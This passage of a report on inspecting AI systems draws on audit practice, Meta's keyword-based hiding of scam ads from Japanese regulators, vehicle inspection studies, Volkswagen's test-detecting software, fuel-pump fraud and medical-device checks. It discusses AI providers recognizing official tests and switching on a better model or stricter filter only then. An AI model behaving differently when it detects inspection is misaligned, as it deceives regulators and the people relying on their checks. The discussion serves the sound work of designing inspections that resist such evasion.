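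A single case is also a small sample. If an organization can't reconstruct 10 percent of its decisions, an inspector who checks one random case has a 10 percent chance of finding the problem, compared with 88 percent for 20 cases. Reconstructing 20 cases might be a lot of work for a small company, though it should be less if the records are in order. Bouzoukas proposes the check but reports no trial results, so we don't know how many organizations would pass, or how often inspectors would accept a tidy file that someone had put together afterwards.

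A complete file can also describe a bad decision. The records may show how a system rejected a qualified applicant, with every date and signature in place. The inspector can then approve the record-keeping and refer the decision to someone who knows about hiring.

### Tools that lend expertise

Software can do some of the work that an inspector isn't trained for. Testing kits, such as Singapore's for AI applications, provide ready-made tests. With automated auditing agents, a person describes what to look for and one model plays the user. Another model may grade the replies, so the inspector might only have to read a score.

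That score depends on several choices the inspector can't see. Specialists have to choose questions that suit the product, because a general set may contain nothing about refunds or drug doses. The tool also has to test the same system customers use, and its grader has to mark answers consistently from one inspection to the next.

Inspectors can partly check that the kit works without understanding its software. Before each visit, they could run it on a stored system with known faults and confirm that it finds them. This would reveal a broken connection or a grader that has started to approve everything, but it wouldn't show that the kit finds every fault.

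It also matters who runs the kit. As calculated earlier, a system with a 7 percent error rate would pass a 300-question test with a 5 percent limit about one time in ten. An operator who runs the test privately seven times, with new questions each time, has a 52 percent chance of getting at least one pass to show the inspector. The inspector should therefore run the test, or the kit should record every attempt in a log the operator can't delete.

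Simple results in the bias audits can be misleading. Gerchick and colleagues describe one audit, based entirely on test data, that displayed its results in green, yellow or red. Every result was green, meaning "clear". Another auditor decided whether tools "passed" various standards even when demographic information was missing for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool. A green result is useful to a non-specialist only if the software can also show red, or withhold a result when too much data is missing.

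### Meta and the Japanese regulators

A simple test can stop working even when the company never gives the inspector a false answer. In 2024, Japanese regulators were worried about fraudulent advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, some with AI-generated celebrity endorsements. Meta, which owns both platforms, lets anyone search their ads by keyword in its Ad Library. According to internal documents in a Reuters investigation, which Carrier Management republished, Meta realized the regulators were using these searches as a "simple test" of how well it dealt with scams.

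Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan used most often to find scam ads. They ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. After a few months, they found fewer than 100 such ads in a week and none in the last four days. A prominent Japanese legislator said publicly that fraudulent ads were decreasing. Japan didn't introduce the rule Meta feared, which would have required the company to verify every advertiser's identity.

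According to the documents, the aim was to make problematic content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists". Meta added the method to a "general global playbook" and built keyword lists for other countries to imitate what regulators there might search for. It also changed the library so that searches showed only active ads by default, which hid the scams it had already removed. Any new search also prompted another check of the ads it returned.

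Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, told Reuters that this was not misleading. He said Meta had removed the ads from its platforms as well as from the library, and that fewer scam ads in the library meant fewer on the platforms. He also said that user reports of scams had fallen by 50 percent in the past year, and he disputed that Meta had tried to weaken regulation.

Stone has a point about the deleted ads. Formal work on manipulated audits mostly concerns providers that change only the inspector's answers, whereas Meta removed scams that could have cost people money. But his conclusion about the platforms as a whole doesn't follow. If staff search for the 500 most popular terms every day and delete the scams they find, those searches will look clean however many scams use other words. The regulators needed to search for terms Meta couldn't predict or take a random sample of all ads, and to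 compare the results with reports from victims.

They could also have tested a specific safeguard. Taiwan has required large platforms to verify all advertisers, and its digital ministry reports that investment scam ads fell by 96 percent over the past year, though it had also introduced other measures. An inspector could test such a rule by trying to buy an ad from an unverified account. This test would not show the rule's effects in other countries. In its own experiments, Meta found that its systems showed more fraudulent ads to users in other countries when Taiwan blocked them.

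## Evidence from vehicle inspection

Car inspectors dealt with fixed procedures, self-reports and cheating manufacturers long before anyone inspected AI. Pennsylvania has required safety inspections since 1929. Researchers still disagree about whether inspections make roads safer, and Volkswagen's emissions fraud went undetected for years.

### Whether inspections prevent crashes

In the largest experiment, which took place in Norway in the late 1980s, Fosser (1992) randomly assigned about 204,000 cars to three groups. Inspectors examined 46,000 cars every year for three years and another 46,000 once, while the other 112,000 had no periodic inspection. Fosser found no link between a car's group and its risk of an accident, according to *The Impact of Periodic Passenger Vehicle Safety Inspection Programs on Roadway Fatalities* (Acharya, AitBihiOuali and colleagues, 2023). Police could still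 stop any of the cars for a random roadside check, so the experiment measured what periodic inspection adds to such checks.

The experiment was large, but it could still have missed a small benefit. Suppose 5 percent of the cars had an accident each year. Over three years, there would be about 6,900 accidents among the cars inspected yearly and 16,800 among those never inspected. Comparing those numbers would reliably detect a 4 percent reduction in accidents but probably miss one of 1 or 2 percent.

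Norway introduced regular car inspections after 1995, under its treaty with the EU. Christensen and Elvik (2007) combined an insurance company's accident records with the road authority's inspection records. Cars with more defects had more accidents. Inspections greatly reduced the number of defects but had no measurable effect on the accident rate.

*It's No Accident* (Hoagland and Woolley, 2018) examines what happened after New Jersey ended its safety inspections in August 2010. No neighboring state had a similar enough record for a fair comparison, so Hoagland and Woolley constructed a "synthetic" New Jersey, an average of states that had kept their inspections, weighted to match New Jersey's record before the change. For yearly deaths from car failure, the weights were about 41 percent for Massachusetts, 32 percent for Virginia and 26 percent for Rhode Island. If inspections had been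 preventing such deaths, the real New Jersey should have had more of them than the synthetic one after inspections ended.

Hoagland and Woolley found no significant increase in deaths from car failure after New Jersey ended its inspections. Deaths were, if anything, slightly lower than in the synthetic state, and the gap didn't widen over the following five years. They repeated the calculation for states that had kept their inspections, as if each had ended them. New Jersey's results were well within the range of results for those states.

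This doesn't rule out that ending inspections led to some deaths, because deaths from car failure are rare and vary from year to year. New Jersey also kept its emissions tests, so its cars still went to testing stations. But the result was similar for crashes of all kinds. The Associated Press (2014) reported that vehicle malfunctions accounted for roughly 2 percent of New Jersey's accidents both before and after the change.

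Acharya and colleagues did find a benefit, estimating from records of fatal crashes in all 50 states that, between 1980 and 2015, states with inspections had 5.5 percent fewer deaths per 100,000 registered cars (95 percent interval, 0.4 to 10.6 percent). They compared each state with itself in other years, after subtracting changes common to all states and adjusting for factors such as income. States have repealed 18 of the 32 programs that existed in 1976 and started no new ones, so their estimate also mostly reflects what happens when inspections end.

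States did not choose at random whether to keep inspections, which could distort the comparison. Acharya and colleagues tried to correct for this with a second statistical method, which also pointed to a benefit. CITA's *The benefits of safety inspection in the US* (2023) discloses that CITA, an international association that promotes vehicle inspection, partly supported the study.

The estimated 5.5 percent reduction in deaths seems high if malfunctions account for only 2 percent of crashes. The gap may exist partly because defects make crashes deadlier. Acharya and colleagues cite a Texas study in which crashes involving a defective vehicle were 3 to 3.5 times as likely to be fatal. At that rate, defects involved in 2 percent of all crashes would be involved in about 6 or 7 percent of fatal ones, and inspections would have to prevent nearly all of those to reduce deaths by 5.5 percent.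 Police may overlook worn brakes when they record a crash, so the real share of crashes involving defects could be higher. Still, the true effect is probably nearer the bottom of the interval, where this study hardly conflicts with the New Jersey study.

Trucks may benefit more from inspection than cars do. *Effects on accidents of technical inspections of heavy goods vehicles in Norway* (2022) reports that accidents fell when Norway increased the number of truck inspections and rose when it reduced them. The study was observational, so other changes at the same time may explain the result.

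### Finding defects and preventing crashes

Inspectors can find and remove many defects without having much effect on crashes. An inspection prevents a crash only if the car has a defect that would have caused one, the inspector finds it, and the owner wouldn't have repaired it in time. Suppose defects cause 2 percent of crashes, inspectors find 70 percent of those defects, and owners would have repaired half of the ones found anyway. Inspections would then prevent 0.7 percent of crashes, which is probably too small an effect for even the Norwegian experiment to have detected.

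Christensen and Elvik suggest two other explanations for their result. Drivers who know their brakes are poor may drive more carefully, then return to their old habits after the repair. Or owners who neglect their cars may also take more risks on the road. In that case, defective cars would have more accidents even if the defects caused none of them, and repairing the cars wouldn't prevent them.

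An inspection program for AI could run into the same problem. Inspectors might make operators correct thousands of wrong answers that customers would have recognized as wrong, while a much rarer error kept costing people money. Users might also check a chatbot's answers less carefully if it displayed a certificate. The number of failed inspections would therefore be a poor measure of the program's value. A regulator could learn more by randomly choosing which operators to inspect in the first year, then comparing complaints, wrongly refused refunds or injuries between inspected and uninspected operators. Norway did something similar with cars. Such a trial would be easier before inspections became compulsory for everyone.

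How long an inspection's benefit lasts is also uncertain. Acharya and colleagues describe a 1986 study from New Zealand in which a car's accident risk rose with the time since its last inspection. If the inspections caused this pattern, more frequent inspections should help. But some owners probably have their cars serviced just before an inspection, which could produce part of the pattern.

### The dispute over older cars

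In April 2025, the European Commission proposed that cars and vans more than ten years old be inspected every year instead of every two years. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which campaigns for safer roads, supported the proposal. According to ETSC's *Roadworthiness vote a missed opportunity for EU road safety* (2026), yearly inspections could prevent around 74 deaths and 850 severe injuries a year in the 11 EU countries that don't yet require them.

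The European Parliament's transport committee rejected the proposal on May 5, 2026. According to the Parliament's *MEPs update requirements for periodic vehicle checks*, the committee considered the measure disproportionate and found too little evidence that it would reduce accidents. Members also pointed out that countries could already require more frequent tests. Jens Gieseke, who led Parliament's work on the law, thought the change would burden poorer car owners, according to Agence Europe's *Periodic roadworthiness tests*.

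National governments had already decided against yearly tests in December 2025. *Roadworthiness package* (Gullentops and Hausner, 2026), a briefing by Parliament's research service, attributes this decision partly to concern about costs for vehicle owners. It also cites the Commission's estimate that its whole package, including yearly tests, would save about 7,000 lives between 2026 and 2050.

The 74 deaths equal about 0.4 percent of the 19,350 road deaths in the EU in 2025, although the share would be higher within the 11 countries. An effect that small would be very hard to detect with any of the methods used in Norway or the US. The committee was therefore right that the evidence was thin, but that doesn't show that yearly tests are useless. Governments have to decide whether to require the tests even though any benefit may be too small to prove.

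Monash University's *Mandatory vehicle inspections* describes a study of New Zealand and the Australian state of Victoria. According to the study, yearly inspections of cars over five years old would reduce crashes in Victoria by around 4 percent at most, probably much less than needed to justify the expense. Stuart Newstead, one of the researchers, described the safety benefits as "at best modest".

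New Zealand is considering less frequent inspections. The New Zealand Ministry of Transport's *Cost benefit analysis of changes to vehicle inspection* finds a net benefit from both options it examines. According to B2B News' *A 21-to-1 bet on thin data*, moving many cars from yearly to two-yearly inspections would save $1.4 billion to $2.1 billion between 2027 and 2055, while additional crashes would cost $83 million to $255 million. These figures are based on the assumption that only 2 percent of crashes involve faults an inspection could find, but the ministry acknowledges that crash reports may leave out some defects. If the true share were 6 percent and the crash costs tripled, they would reach at most about $765 million, which is still less than the lowest estimate of savings.

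AI inspections could have a better ratio of benefits to costs, since one inspection covers everyone who uses the same configuration.

The Council of the EU's *Roadworthiness package* (2026) confirms that Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, reached a provisional agreement on vehicle inspection rules on December 2, 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter controls on odometer fraud and modern car systems inspections* (2026) reports that cars and vans more than four years old will still need an inspection every two years, and that countries may keep more frequent inspections. Authorities will also be able to require an extra safety assessment after a major accident. ETSC says in *EU drops annual checks for older cars in vehicle inspection deal* (2026) that the agreement does the bare minimum for road safety.

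Parliament and the Council must still formally adopt the agreement. Countries will then have three years to write the rules into national law, so drivers may not notice much change until about 2030.

### Volkswagen and the laboratory test

An inspection depends on the car behaving the same way during the test as on the road. For decades, regulators measured the exhaust of new models by running the cars on rollers in a laboratory while a driver followed a published schedule of speeds. The fixed schedule made results comparable but also made the test easy to recognize.

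According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's notice of September 2015, the engine software in Volkswagen's diesel cars monitored steering wheel position, speed, air pressure and how long the engine had been running. A car tested on rollers can go through a range of speeds with its steering wheel almost still, which rarely happens on a road. When the readings matched the laboratory test, the software ran the emissions controls at full strength. At other times it made them less effective, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

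The fraud came to light because researchers measured the exhaust outside the laboratory. In a study published in 2014, a team at West Virginia University put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, which was 0.07 grams per mile, and a Volkswagen Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. Both had met the limit in a California regulator's laboratory. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed at or below the limit on the road, which showed that a diesel could do so and that the portable instruments were not just reading too high.

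Volkswagen at first blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and it recalled cars for a software update. California's regulators tested the updated cars and found they still emitted too much on the road. The company admitted the deception in September 2015, when the regulators were refusing to approve its models for the next year. About 480,000 cars in the US and 11 million worldwide had the deceptive software, and the earliest US cars were from the 2009 model year.

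A periodic inspection that read the cars' fault codes would not have caught Volkswagen's emissions cheating. The software was working as Volkswagen intended, so it had no fault to report. More tests in the same laboratory wouldn't have helped either, since the software would have detected each one.

The road test serves the same purpose as the second source of answers that an AI inspector needs when a provider may recognize the official test. Volkswagen's gap between laboratory and road emissions was easy to interpret because it was so large. Cars without cheating software also emit more on a steep hill or a cold morning, so road emissions 1.3 times the laboratory result would have been weak evidence of cheating. When the EU made road tests part of type approval in 2017, it initially allowed new models to emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides. An AI inspection that allowed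 for mismatches with innocent causes would likewise leave a provider some room to cheat.

The West Virginia tests required specialists and expensive equipment, whereas an AI inspector can make a comparable check with an ordinary account.

### Counting particles at the tailpipe

Car owners were often the ones who cheated on diesel particle filters. The filter in a modern diesel car's exhaust traps nearly all the soot particles. When it clogs, a replacement can cost more than €1,000, and some owners pay a garage to remove it instead. The garage also reprograms the engine computer so it doesn't report the missing part. An inspector who then looks for a warning lamp or reads the fault codes finds nothing wrong.

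The traditional smoke test also often fails to detect a missing filter. The inspector revs the engine while an instrument measures how much light the exhaust blocks. This worked when badly maintained diesels produced visible smoke, but a modern engine can burn cleanly enough to pass without a filter. Gullentops and Hausner report that some tests and equipment used in the EU can no longer detect excessive emissions from the newest combustion engines. A recital in the negotiating texts published by the Council of the EU likewise calls some current methods "inadequate" for cars with modern emission controls.

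Several European countries have therefore introduced a particle count. The inspector puts a probe in the tailpipe while the engine idles, waits for the reading to settle, and notes the number of particles per cubic centimeter of exhaust. The instrument compares the reading with the limit. The measurement takes about a minute.

| Country or body | Start | Limit for newer diesel cars (particles per cubic centimeter) |
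|---|---|---|
| Belgium | July 2022 | 1,000,000 |
| Netherlands | January 2023 | 1,000,000 |
| Germany | July 2023 | 250,000 |
| European Commission (recommendation) | March 2023 | 250,000 |

A car with an intact filter typically produces a few thousand to tens of thousands of particles per cubic centimeter at idle, while one with no filter can produce several million. Because the gap is so wide, an instrument could be wrong by 30 percent and still sort nearly all of these cars correctly. Cars with cracked filters are harder to classify because their readings fall in between. Germany's lower limit should catch more of them, at the risk of failing a few cars whose filters are only slightly worn.

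Field tests in Belgium and the Netherlands before the new rules suggested that very roughly 5 to 10 percent of diesel cars fitted with a filter had a missing or defective one. Those cars are enough to account for most of the soot. If a filter removes 99 percent of the soot and 5 of every 100 cars have no filter, those five emit 500 units of soot while the other 95 cars emit 95 units, so the five produce 84 percent of the total. A test that finds only these cars is therefore useful, even if it can't rank the others.

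The particle count works better than the fault codes because it doesn't rely on software that the owner's garage can reprogram. It also measures the harmful substance itself, whereas a fault code shows only that the engine computer has detected a problem. The instrument is cruder than the one used at type approval, and the engine is tested at idle, which isn't much like driving, but neither limitation matters much when good and bad readings differ by a factor of a hundred.

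Like a vehicle inspector, an AI inspector can often replace a self-report with a direct test. If an operator's control panel shows that the content filter is active, the inspector can send a message that the filter should block. But few AI failures produce such a clear difference between a working system and a faulty one. In a test of 300 questions, systems with true error rates of 4 and 7 percent will often get similar scores, so the inspector can't rely on a crude measurement to distinguish them.

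Unlike most AI tests, particle counting can also catch a fault when the software recognizes the test. If a garage has removed a car's particle filter, software that detects an engine idling at a testing station still can't trap the particles. Volkswagen's cars, by contrast, had working emissions controls that the software could switch on for the test. An AI provider is usually in Volkswagen's position because it can run a better model or a stricter content filter whenever it recognizes an inspector. Direct measurement therefore protects an AI inspector from false self-reports but not from special treatment.

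The particle count also measures only soot, so it would have missed Volkswagen's excess nitrogen oxides. Gullentops and Hausner report that the Council was cautious about nitrogen oxide tests because the new methods were unfinished or used in only a few places. Parliament's committee supported both particle and nitrogen oxide measurements but wanted each country to decide whether to use them.

### Checking a car's software

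The next EU checklist is likely to include checks of the software itself. Under the draft published by the Council of the EU in November 2025, a vehicle can fail inspection if the software version or integrity is incorrect for its anti-lock brakes, its parking brake, or the brakes that hold a bus still while its doors are open. For anti-lock brakes, the draft gives this defect the same grade as a damaged sensor. Of the four levels of check, this is an identity check.

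For this check, the inspector needs a number to read and a list to compare it with. UN Regulation 156, which took effect in 2021 and covers vehicle software updates, allows manufacturers to use a software identification number called the RXSWIN. The X stands for the number of the relevant UN regulation, so the software behind a car's steering approval under Regulation 79, for example, has an R79SWIN. An inspector can read it through the car's standard diagnostic port.

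The manufacturer has to change the number only when a modification to the software requires an extension of the type approval or a new one. For example, the steering number has to change if an update alters how the car steers itself in a way that affects the approval, but it stays the same if the update only corrects a spelling mistake on the dashboard.

AI regulators could also use approval numbers. Tests that compare a system's answers with stored ones often flag harmless changes, and many commercial AI services change at least once a year. Under an approval-number scheme, specialists would decide which changes matter before the inspection, and the inspector would only have to check that the number in service is on the approved list. The scheme would still depend on manufacturers or AI providers correctly deciding which changes to submit for approval.

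A version number also shows only what the software reports about itself. A garage could install altered software that displays the approved number, so the EU draft requires an integrity feature as well. A common way to provide one is to compare a hash of the software with that of the approved version, as in hardware attestation. The hash has to be computed somewhere the garage can't alter, or the altered software could report the right hash.

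Volkswagen's software would probably have passed both a check that it was the approved version and a check for tampering. The company installed the deceptive program at the factory, so it was part of the version the authorities had approved.

| Fault | Fault codes | Software version and integrity | Direct measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner removes the filter and has the engine computer reprogrammed | Miss it | Should catch it | Particle count catches it |
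| Manufacturer's software recognizes the laboratory test | Miss it | Misses it | Road measurement catches it |
| Sensor fails and the car detects this | Catch it | Misses it | May catch it |
| Owner skips a required software update | May miss it | Catches it if the old version is no longer valid | Depends on the fault |

An outdated version can be dangerous if the manufacturer has recalled it. Parliament's committee wanted inspectors to check whether each car had complied with mandatory recalls, and to fail those that hadn't. The Council's draft allows, but does not require, countries to check for recalls where they have identified the underlying faults as affecting safety or the environment. An AI inspector could do the same kind of check. If a model provider has told its customers that a version gives dangerous medical advice, the inspector needs no medical knowledge to see that an operator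 is still using it.

These checks depend on information from the manufacturer. Without a current list of valid versions, the inspector can read the software number but can't tell whether it is correct. Gullentops and Hausner report that the Commission wants manufacturers to give authorities the technical information free of charge so that testing centers can use it. The European carmakers' association accepts that inspections improve road safety but has asked for lighter data-sharing requirements. Inspectors may also be unable to check the software on cars that lack a usable electronic interface.

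### Driver assistance and automated vehicles

Driver-assistance systems are the closest thing in a car to the AI systems an inspector might have to check. Automatic emergency braking uses cameras or radar to detect an obstacle and brakes if the driver doesn't react. Adaptive cruise control uses similar sensors to keep a safe distance from the car ahead. The December 2026 agreement adds both to the EU inspection.

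The Council's draft allows inspectors to activate a safety system and either evaluate its sensor values or measure its performance with external equipment. In a simple version of this test, the car faces a target and the inspector checks whether the sensors detect it at the right distance. This could reveal that a garage mounted a camera at a slightly wrong angle after replacing the windshield, even if the car's software is correct and reports no fault.

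South Korea plans to introduce test benches from 2029. On a bench, a car can run its driver-assistance functions while staying in one place, with simulated traffic or targets in front of it. Inspectors can then test every car in the same situation without a test track. But a car's software could detect a repeatable test and behave differently during it, as Volkswagen's did in emissions tests. The bench would therefore need varied targets and distances, and regulators would have to compare its results with behavior on the road.

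UN experts are working on inspections for cars that drive themselves. GlobalAutoRegs' *Provisions for periodical technical inspections of automated/autonomous vehicles* (2026) summarizes a proposal submitted on May 8, 2026, to the UN group that deals with periodic inspection. It would require:

- test procedures for functions that affect safety, with limit values
- information about the automated driving system's status and faults
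- a common method for inspectors to access the vehicle's data
- a standard specification for the result data

Under the proposal, qualified people would test the car with standard equipment, without taking it apart, to confirm that it is still in proper condition and that its automated driving system works as UN regulations require. This is a useful model for AI inspection because the proposal calls for manufacturers to make their products inspectable. An AI regulator could similarly require a provider to offer a version number, a fault log and a test connection to the system that customers use.

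The EU's position on less automated cars took longer to settle. In May 2026, ETSC welcomed the committee's decision to cover all automated driving systems but warned that it had left a gap for assisted driving systems, which can steer and brake while the driver remains responsible for watching the road. Assisted driving systems are much more common than cars that drive themselves, so leaving them out would exclude many of the systems inspectors are likely to encounter.

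Inspectors are also under pressure to keep the inspection short. A recital in the EU negotiating texts calls for tests that are "relatively simple, quick and inexpensive" while still being effective. An inspector might have time for ten approaches to a target. If the car brakes correctly every time, the inspector can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate in that situation is below about 26 percent. Ten approaches are enough to find a disconnected sensor, but far too few to show that the car will brake for nearly every child who steps into the road.

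At type approval, specialists can test a car model with pedestrians of different sizes, at night and in rain, and repeat the tests thousands of times in simulation. The periodic inspection then checks whether an individual car still has the approved software, whether its sensors still work, and whether it responds to a few simple situations. If the approved design can't recognize a person pushing a bicycle, every car of that model will have the same fault and can still pass inspection. Crash investigators or specialists would have to find the fault, and the manufacturer would have to change the design.

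Periodic inspection works best for faults that develop in individual cars, such as a cracked sensor, a skipped update or a filter that someone removed, though lenient or bribed test stations can pass cars with these faults. AI systems that run on a provider's own servers have relatively few such faults. The closest equivalents are faults in the parts each operator controls, such as the system's standing instructions, its booking database and the arrangements for reaching a person.

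## Evidence from instruments, medical devices, gaming machines and certified software

In several other fields, inspectors bring a reference, such as a five-gallon can, a plastic block that stands in for a breast, or the signature of an approved program. How much a non-specialist can establish depends largely on that reference and on whether the product can detect it.

### Fuel pumps and scales

To test a fuel pump in the US, an inspector pumps fuel into a metal test measure until the display shows five gallons, then reads the true amount from markings on the measure's narrow neck. According to NIST's *Everything you want to know about Commercial Retail Motor Fuel Dispensers*, a pump in use may be off by one cubic inch plus one cubic inch per gallon. On five gallons, that is six cubic inches over or under, or about 0.5 percent. Inspectors test scales similarly, using known weights.

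The written procedure, NIST's *EPO No. 21 Retail Motor-Fuel Dispensers* (2025), leaves little to the inspector's judgment. Inspectors wet the measure beforehand, level it, and read the scale with their eyes at the height of the liquid. They run the pump once at full speed and once slowly, and repeat any test whose result is near the limit. They also confirm that the measure has a valid calibration certificate and unbroken seals.

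The measurement shows how the pump performs on one day, so the inspector also looks for signs that someone has adjusted it between visits. Some pumps have a physical seal that a person must break to reach the adjustment. Others have an electronic counter of changes, and some keep a log with the date and new value of each changed setting. Under the NIST procedure, the seal or record must reveal any software change that affects measurement. If the counter read 014 last year and reads 017 now, the inspector can ask about three changes.

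An AI provider could keep a similar counter for its weights, standing instructions, filters and tools. Inspectors could not seal the counter, because it would run on the provider's servers. They would still have to compare it with the results of black-box identity tests, as they would a list of announced changes.

The NIST procedure also has inspectors verify that a station's errors do not predominantly favor its owner. Without this check, a station could set every pump to give slightly too little fuel and still pass each test. The same rule would be easy to apply to chatbots. Suppose a chatbot is allowed up to 15 wrong answers on 300 refund questions and gives 12, all in the company's favor. The chatbot is within the limit, but if errors were equally likely in both directions, all 12 would favor the company in only about one in 4,000 such inspections, so the pattern needs explaining.

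Official failure rates differ widely, as these figures from Virginia and Wisconsin show.

| Program | Devices inspected | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia, all weighing and measuring devices, year to June 2025 | 89,316 | 24% |
| Wisconsin, fuel pumps, 2025 | 33,809 | 1.5% |
| Wisconsin, retail scales, 2025 | 8,461 | 3.9% |
| Wisconsin, vehicle scales, 2025 | 654 | 18.3% |

The Virginia figures come from the *Annual Report on the Testing and Inspection Activities* (2025) by VDACS, the state's agriculture and consumer department. Most of the devices were fuel pumps. The report describes all the rejected devices as inaccurate, but an earlier VDACS press release explains that rejections also include equipment in disrepair. The *Annual Statistics* from DATCP, Wisconsin's equivalent department, count only pumps that charged for the wrong amount of fuel, so the two sets of figures don't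 show that Virginia's pumps are 16 times worse than Wisconsin's. The Wisconsin statistics also show that only about a quarter of the inaccurate pumps overcharged the customer.

An AI inspection program would likewise need to report missing paperwork separately from wrong answers, because nobody could tell from a combined failure rate how well the systems worked.

British local authorities choose many of their inspections based on complaints and a business's history. The *Section 70 Weights and Measures report 2023 to 2024* shows that the share of businesses that complied at the first visit fell from 81 to 64 percent in a year. According to the report, exact rates of non-compliance can't be inferred from these figures, and the low level of compliance might reflect better targeting. Targeting helps inspectors find faults, but a regulator also needs some randomly chosen visits to learn whether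 compliance is getting worse. Britain has little capacity for either kind of visit, with the equivalent of 207 full-time staff, 31 percent fewer than in 2012–13.

Virginia inspects each device about once every 21 months. If nobody noticed a fault between inspections, it would last about ten and a half months on average. The volume test doesn't measure fuel quality, so Virginia also sends fuel to a laboratory, which found violations in 283 of 4,948 samples.

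### What a physical standard contributes

A test measure lets a non-specialist use a specialist's work. State metrologists have already established how much it holds, so the inspector only has to fill it from the pump and read a scale. The test also measures what the customer is buying. If the measure holds five gallons of fuel, the pump has delivered five gallons, and no grader has to decide whether an answer was acceptable.

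The inspector then has to assume that a pump accurate at five gallons is also accurate at seven. This is reasonable for a mechanical meter, since the same parts turn for every gallon, but it isn't safe with software. In a 1990s fraud in Southern California, someone altered circuit boards in pumps at stations that Mepco Oil owned or managed, so that the pumps gave less fuel than they displayed. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Keeping Tabs on Weights and Measures That Don't Add Up*, the pumps were accurate at one, five and ten gallons, the amounts that inspectors routinely tested.

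The gas pump scheme lasted about a year and brought in about $1 million, though the average customer lost only a dollar. The Los Angeles Times article *Area Gas Pump Survey Shows No Tampering* reports that it involved 140 pump meters at 12 stations. After tips from consumers, undercover inspectors pumped unusual amounts of gas and found that the pumps delivered less than they charged for. A station owner and his brother pleaded guilty to conspiracy in 1999, according to *A measure of good news?* on Zev Yaroslavsky's website.

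The fraud worked because the reference measure made the test predictable. A measure with a graduated neck can be read only when it is almost exactly full, so inspectors had to draw round amounts. To catch the fraud, they needed only to draw an amount that the programmer hadn't expected, not better equipment.

For AI, the obvious counterpart to the five-gallon measure used to test pumps is a set of questions with an answer key. A question becomes less useful once a provider has seen it, whereas the measure still holds five gallons after ten thousand pumps have filled it. A good answer to one question is also weaker evidence about the next answer than an accurate five-gallon delivery is about a seven-gallon one.

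A better counterpart, where possible, is a method for making new questions with known answers. To check an AI transcription service, an inspector could have several people read a newly written text aloud, then count the wrong words in the transcript. To check a system that processes invoices, the inspector could use software to generate 300 new invoices with known totals, dates and tax rates, though these would have to pass for real ones. The provider could know the whole method and still have no answers to memorize.

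This works for tasks in which the inspector can decide on the right answer before creating the input, but not for a chatbot that gives divorce advice, because the inspector can write a new question without knowing the correct answer.

### The mammography phantom

Every mammography facility in the US has a yearly inspection. According to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which enforces the rules, the inspector gives at least five business days' notice and needs each machine for about 20 minutes. During that time, the inspector watches a technologist X-ray a phantom, a block that absorbs X-rays much as a breast does, and then scores the image.

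The traditional mammography phantom, a test object X-rayed in place of a patient, contains six fibers, five groups of specks and five lumps, in decreasing sizes, that imitate signs of disease. To pass, the image must show at least four fibers, three groups of specks and three lumps. Because the manufacturer puts these objects in known places, the inspector can score the image without the years of training needed to find cancer in a patient. A medical physicist separately examines each machine and measures the radiation dose, so the inspector can check the physicist's report instead of repeating all the work.

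Reading the phantom still takes some judgment, since one inspector may see a faint fiber that another cannot. In the program's early years, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies, found in *FDA's Mammography Inspections* that the test's procedures were inadequate and its results could vary.

The same investigation provides some evidence that inspections improved compliance. The GAO reported that of about 1,500 facilities inspected twice by mid-1996, 26 percent had significant violations at the first inspection and about 10 percent at the second. There was no comparison group, and some facilities may only have learned what inspectors look for. But the requirements concerned things like equipment and records, and learning to pass an inspection of these often means fixing the problem.

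More recently, 76.7 percent of inspections in the first months of fiscal 2025 found no noncompliance, according to FDA's *MQSA National Statistics*. The most serious finding was at Level 2 in 22.1 percent of inspections and at Level 1 in 1.2 percent. The National Academies' *Improving Breast Imaging Quality Standards* (2005) defines Level 1 as a failure that may seriously compromise the quality of mammography and says the facility must respond within 15 days, compared with 30 days for Level 2.

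These rates depend heavily on what inspectors ask. In 2017, the FDA added questions about how facilities maintain image quality, such as whether anyone regularly reviews images and corrects problems. *FDA Finds Widespread Process Deficiencies at Mammography Facilities* (Mezher, 2017) reported that nearly half of the facilities inspected in the first six months had at least one deficiency. Yet according to an FDA report, 82.6 percent of facilities had no violations in 2018, a lower share than in 2017. Most of the deficiencies found with the new questions apparently didn't count as violations.

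The phantom test can't show whether technologists position patients well, because a block of plastic is easy to position. It also can't show whether a radiologist overlooks a tumor in a good image. It might well miss the small scanner update that tripled an AI system's recall rate, because the score depends on what a person can see.

### Scheduled checks of hospital equipment

Hospital technicians check defibrillators, monitors and ventilators at regular intervals, partly to find hidden failures, which users can't detect without special equipment. *Evidence-based medical equipment management* (Iadanza, Gonnelli and colleagues, 2019) classified the results of such checks on 13 kinds of equipment in operating rooms and intensive care units at a large hospital in Florence from 2012 to 2016. The checks found no faults in telemetry devices or aspirators. The highest average fault rates were 4.3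 percent for pulse oximeters and 4.2 percent for defibrillators. These figures include flat batteries and broken accessories, so hidden failures were rarer.

Staff found far more faults than the scheduled checks did. The records cover 6,246 checks and 3,581 repair calls, and about 2,900 real faults remain after excluding 684 false alarms. Even if every kind of equipment had matched the pulse oximeters, the scheduled checks would have found only about 270. Users of AI systems also found many of the published faults before inspectors or engineers did, so an inspection program should probably include an easy way to report problems.

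Other hospitals have found many more hidden faults. *Two Different Maintenance Strategies in the Hospital Environment* (Sezdi, 2016) reports that 126 of 589 older high-risk devices, about one in five, failed tests at a hospital in Istanbul. *Critical Device Reliability Assessment in Healthcare Services* cites an investigation of six kinds of high-risk device in which 58 percent failed a performance test. It also cites earlier investigations that found failure rates of 21 and 26 percent.

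The results don't necessarily conflict. The Istanbul hospital had done no preventive maintenance before, while the Florence hospital had been checking its equipment for years. The Istanbul staff also compared each device's output with calibrated instruments, while Iadanza and colleagues relied on technicians' written reports. A low fault rate can therefore mean that the equipment is sound, that earlier checks have worked, or that the current check isn't sensitive. The first round of AI inspections may find many faults because, as in Istanbul, no earlier checks will have caught them.

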